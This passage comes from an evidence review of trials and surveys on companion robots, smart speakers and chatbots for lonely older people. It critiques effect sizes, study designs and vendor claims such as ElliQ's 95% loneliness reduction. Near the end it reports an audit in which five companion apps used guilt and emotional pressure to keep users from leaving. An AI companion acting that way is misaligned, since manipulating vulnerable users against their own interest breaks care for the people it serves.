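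Lower burden, if it held up, would benefit carers first. Residents might benefit too, since staff who find their work less distressing may stay longer and be more patient with them. However, the trial did not measure whether residents were less lonely or received more attention.

### Pooled results

Kim and Jeon's review, whose search ran to April 2026, is the newest meta-analysis. It covers 34 trials with 2,476 participants, including children with autism and children in hospital. The table gives its results for the five outcomes most relevant to older people, in standard deviations. A positive number means the robot group did better.

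| Outcome | Trials | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | Prediction interval for a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 |

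The only statistically significant result was for neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad category that includes agitation, anxiety and delusions. That result lost significance in five of the six analyses that each left out one trial. Kim and Jeon rate the certainty of this result as low and that of the others as very low, and conclude that the evidence does not support routine use.

The first two rows also overlap, because three of the six results for neuropsychiatric symptoms are agitation or anxiety scores that Kim and Jeon also used in their agitation analysis. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, pooled five studies of neuropsychiatric symptoms and found an improvement of only 0.09, with an interval that included zero.

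Earlier reviews were more positive about the effect on agitation. Abbott and colleagues found a reduction of 0.32 standard deviations, Lu and colleagues 0.37, and Fan and colleagues 0.36, all statistically significant. Kim and Jeon's estimate is almost the same size, but they used a more cautious method that gives wider intervals when there are few trials. The reviews therefore broadly agree on the likely size of the effect and differ mainly on how certain it is. They share several trials, so their results are not independent.

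Some of these results depend heavily on one American trial of PARO, which reports its findings inconsistently. Its table lists changes in anxiety and depression scores as positive numbers, and its abstract says the scores increased, but its conclusion says anxiety decreased. Kim and Jeon took the numbers to mean improvement, while Lu and colleagues list the trial as showing an increase in both. When Kim and Jeon left the trial out, their only significant result was no longer significant. Fan and colleagues' finding that robots reduce anxiety is based on this trial and one other, with 102 people in total.

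Fan and colleagues also found a larger benefit for depression in programs that lasted 12 weeks, which seems at odds with the Australian trial, where pleasure faded over time. Their analysis again includes the American trial. Longer programs may also differ in other ways, such as having staff lead the sessions, so the result does not show that people benefit more the longer they have a robot.

### Loneliness, human contact and death

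Few of these trials measured loneliness. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* counts only three randomized trials in care facilities that did. One reason is probably that people with severe dementia may no longer be able to answer a loneliness questionnaire. The residents in the St. Louis trial did not have dementia, and only about half of those in the Auckland trial had cognitive impairment.

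Abbott and colleagues pooled these two trials and found that robots reduced loneliness by 0.51 standard deviations compared with usual care. The students' telephone calls in Texas reduced it by about as much, but the interval for the robots runs from a reduction of 1.24 to an increase of 0.22. A larger meta-analysis, *Wired for companionship*, reports a reduction of 0.59 among older people, but only 8 of its 19 studies had a control group, and the other 11 add little evidence.

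Evidence of human contact is even harder to find in the results. Many trials report "engagement" or "social interaction," which can include looking at the robot or talking to it. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of earlier reviews, cites a pooled improvement of 0.49 standard deviations in social interaction, based on observers' records of facial, physical and verbal engagement. A resident could score well on such a measure by talking to PARO, without speaking to another person.

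The Auckland observations are more useful because they include conversations between residents. In the studies Abbott and colleagues reviewed, staff and relatives also described robots as icebreakers that made visits easier. None of this shows whether residents had more human contact over a whole week, or whether staff spent less time with them once they had a robot.

Company might also affect survival through movement and sleep. Fan and colleagues combined two trials of PARO in which residents wore armbands that recorded both. Residents with PARO spent about half an hour less lying down during the day, but they did not take more steps or sleep clearly better at night.

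The Australian trial reported deaths only as a reason why residents left the study. Between the start of the trial and the fifteenth week, 26 of the 415 residents died: 7 of the 138 with PARO, 14 of the 140 with the toy and 5 of the 137 under usual care. These are too few deaths to show whether PARO affected mortality. The death rate with PARO was about half the rate with the toy (95% confidence interval for the ratio about 0.2 to 1.2) and 39% higher than the rate under usual care (about 0.5 to 4.3), even without allowing for differences between homes.

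## Trials of robots and voice assistants in older people's homes

Public programs mostly put companion robots in private homes, where the evidence is thinner than in care homes. The best trial of a talking robot at home found a modest fall in loneliness over four weeks, but human operators wrote the robot's replies. The evidence for ElliQ, a tabletop device that several American states supply, comes mainly from surveys of people already using it, and its maker ran the largest survey.

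### Living with a device

Care-home trials mostly tested short sessions, whereas a device in a person's own home stays there. That person often lives alone, with no staff member who could use it to start a conversation. A talking device can remind its owner to take a pill and can also call her son. If she becomes less lonely, the call may have helped more than anything the device said.

Use of these devices varies widely. In *A Social Robot in Home Care*, 30 people aged 51 to 88 had an AI robot running day and night for six weeks and used its features 23.4 times a day on average. In *Predicting Older Adults’ Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025), only 40.8% of 191 people aged 65 and over actively interacted with their robot. A trial that counts everyone who received a device therefore includes people who ignored it, unlike a survey of regular users.

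### A robot with human operators

Hiroshi Murayama and Mai Takase ran the Japanese trial reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. They recruited people aged 65 and over who lived alone in or near Tokyo, had no cognitive or physical impairment, and scored at least 6 on a short loneliness questionnaire with a range of 3 to 12. They randomly assigned 36 people to four weeks with a robot and 37 to a group that had no device but was offered a robot afterward. The 68 people who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women.

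The robot, BOCCO emo, is a small humanoid. Participants told it about their day or their worries, and it sent each voice message to a trained operator, who wrote a reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts, so people could get an answer at any hour. Relatives could send messages from a smartphone in the same way. The robot automatically gave quizzes, greetings and reminders about medicines, meals and appointments. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day with the robot.

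Average loneliness, on the scale from 20 to 80, fell from 41.2 to 37.4 with the robot and from 39.3 to 38.9 without it. Murayama and Takase estimated the difference between the two changes at 3.1 points, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.9. This difference is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, or about half the effect of the students' telephone calls in Texas. It is just above the 2.86 points that Tang and colleagues treated as the smallest improvement that matters to a person, though the interval includes much smaller benefits. Murayama and Takase designed the trial to detect a difference of 7 points, as found in the Auckland trial of PARO.

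Well-being also improved more with the robot, by 1.9 points on a 25-point scale (0.1 to 3.7). The robot had no clear effect on depression or self-rated health.

The robot did not measurably change how often people saw or spoke to friends, neighbors and relatives. Both groups reported about 37 contacts a month before and after the trial, and the change differed between groups by 0.1 contacts (−7.6 to 7.8). Murayama and Takase nevertheless conclude from participants' written comments that the robot led to more frequent social interaction. Only 5 of the 42 points they identified in the comments were about social interaction. One woman had shown the robot to her friends, and another had enjoyed talking to her daughter and grandchildren through it. Both experiences could be genuine but add little to the number of contacts in a month.

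The questions about contact did not cover the operators who spoke through the robot, so the count missed several short exchanges a day with another person. Because participants were largely talking to these operators, the trial tested something close to a messaging service with a robot's voice. One 90-year-old participant wrote that talking to BOCCO was similar to talking to a person.

Murayama and Takase think their results probably apply to automated robots too, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. But similar comments don't imply an equal effect on loneliness, and Murayama and Takase also suggest that the human replies may have contributed to their results.

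The trial also can't show who benefits most. Murayama and Takase did not analyze subgroups, and all four men who finished were in the robot group. Heart disease was more common in the robot group, affecting 14 of the 34 people with a robot and 4 of the 34 without.

SECOM, a security company that helps run the messaging service, paid for the trial. It had no role in the design or analysis, but its staff handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robots. Participants completed the forms themselves, but some may still have given more positive answers because the company had just lent them a robot for a month at no charge.

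### Robot pets at home

Steven Albert and colleagues tested low-cost robot pets in a pilot trial at the University of Pittsburgh. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025), 50 people aged 60 and over, 24 of whom had dementia, took part with their caregivers. Half chose a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy at the start, and the rest received a pet four weeks later.

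Caregivers rated the older people's emotions. Scores for positive emotion rose from 40.7 to 45.9 with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 without one. Negative emotion declined slightly in both groups.

The two groups' changes in positive emotion differed by 7.3 points, but the pet group started 3 points lower and finished 4.3 points higher. Part of its gain could be a return to normal after a low first score. The caregivers also knew who had a pet and may have expected it to help. Since nobody interviewed the older people, the trial cannot show whether they felt less lonely.

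Even owners who did not play with their robot pets showed them to other people and talked about them. Albert and colleagues suggest that a future trial should compare a robot pet with a stuffed animal. The stuffed animal might do nearly as well, since the switched-off PARO differed little from the working one in the Australian trial.

*A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions* (Rebola and Malle, 2021) followed 19 people in independent and assisted living who had a robot pet for six months. Loneliness did not fall, probably because participants reported little of it at the start. They also reported little depression, which did not fall either. The result leaves open whether robot pets help lonely people, but it is a reason to screen for loneliness before handing them out.

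In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling (2026) lent a robot dinosaur to 29 people who lived in the community or in nursing homes. Most used it slightly less as the days passed, and by the end some measures of acceptance had fallen, particularly among people with less social support. Baisch and Kolling suggest that a robot may make people more aware of their loneliness.

That is possible, but the results offer little evidence for it. Changes in daily use were unrelated to loneliness, and having little social support is not the same as feeling lonely. Acceptance at the start was associated with social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle of friends. If people with few friends began with higher hopes for the dinosaur, they could also have been more disappointed by it. A comparison group given an ordinary toy would help to separate these explanations.

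### People with cognitive impairment

The engAGE trials lasted much longer, but they did not put a robot in anyone's home. In *Older people with mild cognitive impairment engaged by social robot-based intervention*, Amabili, Maranesi and colleagues (2026) tested a six-month program in Italy, Switzerland and Norway. Participants had mild cognitive impairment, which means more trouble with memory or thinking than is normal for their age, but not dementia. According to the trial's protocol, *Managing Cognitive Decline Through a Social Robot–Based Intervention*, a humanoid robot called Pepper led weekly sessions at health or day centers, supervised by a psychologist or therapist. At home, participants used a tablet and wore an activity tracker.

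Of the 50 people who enrolled, 44 completed the final assessment, 36 in the program and only 8 in the comparison group. Average loneliness fell from 45.2 to 37.9 among Italians in the program but rose significantly among the Swiss. Memory complaints eased slightly in the program group, while scores on a cognitive test barely changed.

The improvement of about 7 points in the Italian program is more than twice the effect in the Japanese trial. But it is a before-and-after change, and the program included a weekly group session with other people. The Swiss result makes it hard to conclude that the technology reliably reduces loneliness. Four of the 15 authors worked for companies, according to the affiliations in the protocol.

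In a 16-week study, Nagata, Satake and their colleagues (2025) placed a conversational robot in the homes of cognitively impaired people who lived alone. They found the arrangement workable and popular with users, and recommended a controlled trial to test its effect on loneliness and depression.

### South Korean studies

*Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (July 2026) examined AI care robots for older South Koreans living alone. It used an explanatory sequential design, in which researchers analyze measurements first and then collect people's own accounts to explain them. Interviews can show, for example, whether users valued conversation or reminders more, but not how the same people would have felt without a robot.

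The figures South Jeolla Province announced for the robot dogs in Mokpo compare recipients' results only with their own earlier results. The Asia Business Daily reports that the average depression score fell from 7.34 to 2.74, and that 32 of the 33 people at risk of depression returned to the normal range. The proportion who said they took their medicines on time rose from 20% to 80%.

A 97% recovery rate would be extraordinary for any depression treatment. Other help that arrived with the dogs, or a wish to please the interviewers, could explain much of it. The change in medicine-taking, if real, might matter more for survival, and researchers could check it with pill counts or pharmacy records.

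A randomized trial described in ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* may provide better evidence on automated conversation. It tests care calls from a large language model among clients of four South Korean welfare centers. The outcomes include loneliness, well-being, and physical and cognitive function.

### The surveys behind ElliQ

The main published evidence for ElliQ is a survey in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). Dor Skuler, who runs ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, is a co-author. Elizabeth Broadbent, of the University of Auckland, said that the company had primarily run the study itself, according to *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024).

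The survey went to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days through health and aging programs, and 173 answered. ElliQ itself presented the questions. Of those who answered, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot and 56% that it helped them connect with other people, while 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better.

These percentages cover only people who kept ElliQ beyond the first month and answered the survey, and they had used it on more days than those who did not answer. The 80% amounts to about 138 of the 278 people approached, so if none of the others felt less lonely, the figure among everyone approached would be about 50%. Respondents also judged the robot's effect on themselves, with no measure of their loneliness from before it arrived. Some may have been reluctant to give the device negative answers about itself.

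The company published a higher figure from the same 173 replies. In *The Results Are In*, a post on its website, Andruszkiewicz (2023) wrote that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents. The extra 16 percentage points probably come from people who chose a weaker form of agreement. Broadbent and colleagues' figure for quality of life similarly rises from 74% to 90% when it includes people who answered "somewhat better."

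According to Broadbent and colleagues, New York's Office for the Aging based its claim of a 95% reduction in loneliness on just 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, some of whom were also among the 173. The office and the company announced the figure in a joint statement, reproduced in SeniorTrade's *NYSOFA’s Rollout of ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*. The pilot was meant to reach more than 800 people. Small's Entrepreneur article, *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, still repeated the claim in February 2026.

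In a press article, Demaitre describes the survey as having "randomized controls," but it had no control group. The article quotes Broadbent saying that a randomized trial would be the next step.

New York's usage figures are also for active users, who interacted with ElliQ about 37 times a day for a total of about 23 minutes (Hoodline, 2026). That averages 37 seconds per interaction, enough for a greeting, a reminder or a short exchange. Frequent use suggests that these people found the device useful or enjoyable, but not necessarily that they became less lonely.

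Researchers outside the company that makes ElliQ have produced much less evidence about it. Kang, Kim and Pelish (2026), in *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People*, interviewed nine people who had received ElliQ free from a local aging office. They reported that it helped with loneliness but not with physical health. Two of the nine had returned it, partly because of privacy concerns. Kang and colleagues also wrote that no study had systematically assessed ElliQ's benefits.

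Veeva's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults in reducing loneliness* lists a planned randomized trial at Baycrest, a Canadian center for older people, that would compare ElliQ users with people on a waiting list. Broadbent and colleagues cite no results from it. Intuition Robotics (2026) calls Washington's decision to cover ElliQ "landmark."

### Video calls through a smart speaker

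A device may also relieve loneliness by connecting its owner to other people. Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, gave Amazon Echo devices to 34 people with an average age of 77 who lived alone in independent living facilities. Some facilities received the audio-only Echo Dot, and others received the Echo Show, which has a screen and can make video calls. For 12 weeks, participants followed a daily routine of at least half an hour that included greetings, music, jokes, riddles, meditation and calls to people they already knew.

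Loneliness fell by an average of 0.41 points in the video group and 0.14 in the audio group, on a 1-to-4 scale. On the 20-to-80 version of the same questionnaire, those changes would be about 8 and 3 points. Perceived support from other people also rose more with video, by 0.76 points compared with 0.20 on a seven-point scale.

Jones and colleagues' main explanation is that older people take in information better when they can see as well as hear it. They also suggest that seeing another person's face creates a stronger sense of presence. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes how a participant it calls Richard video-called his niece while she was driving a combine harvester. He had not seen her for a long time, and Valerie Jones recalled, "His face lit up."

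Calls could plausibly explain the advantage of video, particularly since perceived support rose too. However, Jones and colleagues did not separate the effect of calls from that of everything else on the screen, and music was the most common activity. Residents might also have differed between facilities in ways unrelated to the device. The study had no group without an Echo, and it began just after many American cities had relaxed their COVID-19 restrictions, when loneliness might have been falling anyway.

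If calls explain the result, it supports giving older people an easy way to see their relatives, but it does not show that talking to Alexa, the Echo's AI assistant, would help someone who has nobody to call.

### How the studies compare

| Device | Source | People in the results | Length of use | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOCCO emo, with human operators | Murayama and Takase | 68 | 4 weeks | No device | Loneliness fell 3.1 points more with the robot |
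| Robot pets | Psychiatric News Alert | 50 | 4 weeks | No pet until the end | Caregivers saw more positive emotion |
| Pepper sessions, tablet and tracker | Amabili and colleagues | 44 | 6 months | 8 people outside the program | Loneliness fell in Italy and rose in Switzerland |
| Pleo | Baisch and Kolling | 29 | 2 weeks | None | Some measures of acceptance fell |
| Amazon Echo | Jones and colleagues | 34 | 12 weeks | Video against audio | Loneliness fell more with video |
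| ElliQ | Broadbent and colleagues | 173 | At least 30 days | None | 80% said they felt less lonely |

The Japanese trial supports the narrow claim that a robot relaying human replies can modestly reduce loneliness for a month. Only 5 of the 73 participants dropped out, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison group also improved slightly, so looking at the robot group alone would have overstated the benefit by about a fifth. The Pittsburgh trial supports the weaker claim that robot pets may improve people's mood, as judged by their caregivers.

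Most of the continuing ElliQ users who answered a survey thought it eased their loneliness, but the claim that it reduces loneliness by 95% has no sound basis. The Echo study is more independent, since all its authors work at universities, but it only compares one device with another. None of the six studies tested whether an automated talking device reduces loneliness compared with no device, which is the comparison most relevant to the products that states are buying.

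The Japanese trial was also too short to show whether its benefit would last, and in the Australian trial residents' pleasure in PARO faded within ten weeks. If the benefit did last, and if loneliness causes all the extra deaths associated with it, the robot would lower the death rate by about 2.5%, based on Yoneda and colleagues' estimate of 5% per point on a ten-point scale.

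## Experiments with companion chatbots

Unlike talking robots in the home, chatbots have been tested in several experiments that compared users with people who had no machine to talk to. People felt less lonely straight after a chat, but two experiments lasting two or three weeks found no lasting benefit, and loneliness rose in the largest experiment, which lasted four weeks. One six-week study was more favorable. Most participants were students or people of working age, so the results are only a rough guide to how chatbots would affect an isolated 80-year-old.

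### Fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, recruited people online to spend 15 minutes texting with a chatbot, texting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group texted with a chatbot that pretended to be a person. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and played a talkative, upbeat companion named Jessie. Before and after the 15 minutes, participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale.

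| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Texting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Texting with a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

The paper is best known for the finding that the chatbot worked about as well as a person. That person was a stranger taking part in the same study, and the groups were small. The test statistics imply that the true difference between the chatbot and the person could be 6 or 7 points in either direction, which is as large as the effect itself. It is also unclear whether the chatbot worked better than YouTube, since its advantage of 3.7 points has a confidence interval of roughly −1 to 8. The chatbot was clearly better than doing nothing, but participants in that condition sat without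 a phone, a television, a pet or another person.

A larger experiment in the same paper tested what made the chat helpful. In it, 1,381 people each chatted for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4, a later model. One was the companion, one was an assistant that would discuss any topic but showed no emotion, and one could do only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not clearly change with the third. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant.

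The comparison among the three groups is stronger evidence than the comparison with a stranger. All three groups spent the same time typing to a machine, so attention and novelty alone can't explain why the companion did better. A warm manner seems to provide relief, at least for a few minutes.

### A week

De Freitas and colleagues then asked people to chat with the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The analysis covered 314 people who did so and 362 who only reported their loneliness each day. In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. Loneliness fell after the chats on all seven days, so people did not quickly tire of the chatbot.

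Any relief from one day's chat had apparently gone by the next. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, by an estimated 0.9 points a day among people who chatted and 1.4 among those who did not. On the second, third and fifth days, the comparison group's average loneliness scores were 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1, on the whole no higher than the chatbot group's scores before its chats.

De Freitas and colleagues concluded that AI companions reduce loneliness by comparing scores taken just after a chat with the other group's single daily score. In the abstract of their working paper, they described a companion that "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week." They described the result more accurately in the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use."

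### Two and three weeks

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, looked for a lasting effect among 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, texted with a chatbot named Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam was instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, where Li did the research. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, as 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reported. It fell by about 2% among both those who texted Sam and those who kept a journal.

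The journal was a slight active control, but without it Sam's 2% might have passed for a small benefit.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after texting it than after writing in the journal. But the students expressed far less empathy toward Sam than toward a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end.

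The human partners met the students briefly in person before they began texting, which gave them an advantage unrelated to being human. De Freitas (2026) raises this objection in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting might explain why peers did better than Sam, but not why Sam did no better than a journal, which a poor memory might explain. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement, although texting a peer still helped.

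Li's results also cast some doubt on Murayama and Takase's suggestion that their robot would probably work with automated replies too. A supportive machine and a human partner had different effects on these students, even though both communicated by text.

In another two-week experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely, though only 442 people answered that survey.

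The benefit from giving up AI was small and had little to do with companionship. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have made a point of seeing friends. Zhao and colleagues found no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

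*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, a popular companion app, for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults, aged 34 on average, to chat with it or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Screenshots showed that participants did so 6.6 days a week on average. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

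With about 78 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, which is about the size of the effect of the students' telephone calls in Texas. Replika therefore seems unlikely to have had a benefit that large, but it could have had a smaller one.

After one week, Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game players (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale). They did so again after two weeks, but not after three. Participants answered questions about whether they wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. A higher score could mean that the chats had encouraged them to seek people out or had left them unsatisfied.

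Guingrich and Graziano were particularly interested in anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as consciousness to nonhuman things. Users who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives (0.52), generally for the better. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, and that this perception causes it to affect their relationships.

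Participants were not randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, though, so the experiment did not test that explanation directly. People who saw it that way scored no differently on the social health questionnaire. Some players also attributed human qualities to the word games, and they too reported larger effects on their social lives (0.33). Some people may give higher answers to any question of this kind.

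### Four weeks and longer

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss assigned personal topics, assigned impersonal topics or anything they liked. Neither voice nor topic made much difference to loneliness, with estimated effects of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

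Even these small estimates are hard to interpret because they are adjusted for the time people spent chatting. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. If the expressive voice keeps people talking longer, and talking longer makes them lonelier, then adjusting for time hides some of the voice's harm.

People who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Participants chose how long to talk, averaging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, so this comparison wasn't randomized. Suppose a man's wife goes into hospital in the second week. He talks to ChatGPT for half an hour every evening, sees less of his friends and finishes the month lonelier. His wife's illness caused both the long chats and the loneliness, and adjusting for his loneliness on the first day can't remove its influence.

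A year-long survey by members of Li's team has the same problem, since chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other. Zhao and colleagues did randomly assign people to stop using AI, and found that those who had used it more each day benefited no more from stopping than those who had used it less.

Fang and colleagues' participants became slightly less lonely on average during the month, and they also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. Holidays or a change of season could have produced the same scores. In the one-week experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell even among people who never chatted, by about 1.4 points a day, which over six days adds up to more than the relief from a chat. A trial in which everyone has a chatbot can show whether one kind works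 better than another, but it can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked for 28 days, while a comparison group carried on as usual. The study covered 12,365 French adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those assigned to the conversations became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, and ate dinner alone more often, though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

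In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking through a worry might help someone resolve it or keep them dwelling on it, and a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel might make reconciliation less likely. They also chose their outcomes in advance, so they are less likely to have picked out a few bad results afterward. The planned sample was large enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations, about an eighth of the effect of the Texas calls, so a statistically clear harm could be too small for most people to notice.

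The harm may also have come from the assignment more than from the AI. Thinking about their troubles every day for a month could make people feel worse even if they wrote in a diary instead. Fang and colleagues found that people with set personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, although both groups used ChatGPT. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), another four-week trial of ChatGPT with the same three kinds of topic, emotional support made up 43% of conversations on set personal topics but only 10% when people chose the topic. Evidently, people told to talk about personal matters have conversations that most users would not start on their own.

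The longest of these studies, a six-week study described in De Freitas's review, had the most favorable result. College students given a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely than students without one, and felt more connected to their university. An app designed for well-being may help in ways that open-ended chat does not, just as structured calls in Hong Kong did slightly better than friendly ones. But the comparison group was given no other activity, and in Li's experiment writing a sentence a day in a journal did as much as a chatbot.

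Better language models might also change the results. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, which is far behind current models. Participants in the French trial still became lonelier, and that trial is a better guide to recent models. They could choose their own tool, and the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), scheduled the conversations for January and February 2026.

### Momentary and lasting loneliness

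Relief within minutes and no improvement after weeks are compatible, because the experiments measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, whereas the UCLA scale in Guingrich and Graziano's study asked how often they felt lonely. A person's loneliness at any moment has two parts:

loneliness now = usual level + passing change

A kind conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an hour without changing their usual level of loneliness, which depends on more lasting circumstances, such as whether they have a friend to confide in or have recently lost a husband.

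In a hypothetical example, a daily chat lowers a woman's loneliness by 6 points out of 100 for two of her 16 waking hours. Her average over the day falls by 6 × 2/16, or 0.75 points. On the scale De Freitas and colleagues used, that is about 0.03 standard deviations, half the smallest effect that even the French trial could reliably detect. Real relief could therefore recur every day without showing up in a monthly questionnaire. If the chat replaces a phone call to her sister, she also loses any benefit from the call, and her average loneliness could rise.

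Nicholas Epley, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person. The users in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments did feel heard. Both could be true, since someone can feel heard in a single conversation with a stranger, without the shared history that being known usually requires.

The existing evidence on survival concerns people's usual level of loneliness. UK Biobank asked people whether they *often* felt lonely, not how they felt after a pleasant 15 minutes. Multiplying a 6-point drop after a chat by Yoneda and colleagues' 5% per point therefore would not give a valid estimate of the reduction in mortality.

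### Isolated people in their eighties

Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student experiment, told UBC that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as elderly adults, because students have many other chances to socialize. This is plausible. People in the French trial ate more dinners alone, but a widow who already eats alone every night has no shared dinners to lose. She may also have nothing else to do with her afternoon, and De Freitas and colleagues' participants felt lonelier after 15 minutes of doing nothing. But most older people have a television, so YouTube is a more realistic comparison, and the chatbot had no clear advantage over it.

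An isolated person may also need a lasting reduction in loneliness, which the longer experiments mostly failed to find. A new student's loneliness may pass as she makes friends, but an 80-year-old whose friends have died is likely to stay lonely unless something changes her usual level of loneliness. If she has only one regular visitor, she may also lose more if a chatbot replaces human contact.

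Practical differences make the results harder to apply. Guingrich and Graziano paid people $110 to complete the study, with bonuses for frequent use, and sent them reminders. Few of Li's students kept texting Sam after the experiment ended. Many older people would find speech easier than typing, but about 70% of Fang and colleagues' participants, who were younger, had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. A device such as ElliQ starts conversations itself, which could help someone who would never think to open an app.

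Evidence from older people is less rigorous. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is probably the ElliQ program, which had no comparison group. The South Korean trial of automated care calls would be a much better test because its participants resemble the people who now receive companion devices.

Human company is sometimes easier to find than advocates of chatbots assume. The human partners in Li's study were also participants, so each pairing offered company to two people and needed no outside volunteers. The Texas telephone trial ran with only sixteen young callers. A welfare office could put two housebound clients in touch by phone, though some pairs would not get on, and deafness or dementia would rule out others. The case for a chatbot is stronger for people who cannot manage such a call, do not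 want one, or need company when nobody else is awake.

Some companion products, such as Hyodol, offer what Li thought Sam lacked, a chance to care for someone. De Freitas warns that appeals for care can make it harder for people to stop using a companion, and that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible. His review cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional pressure, such as guilt, when users tried to leave. A doll that gives a widow a sense of purpose might therefore also make her reluctant to go out. Sam didn't ask users for care, so Li's experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

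## Whether machines replace or add to human contact

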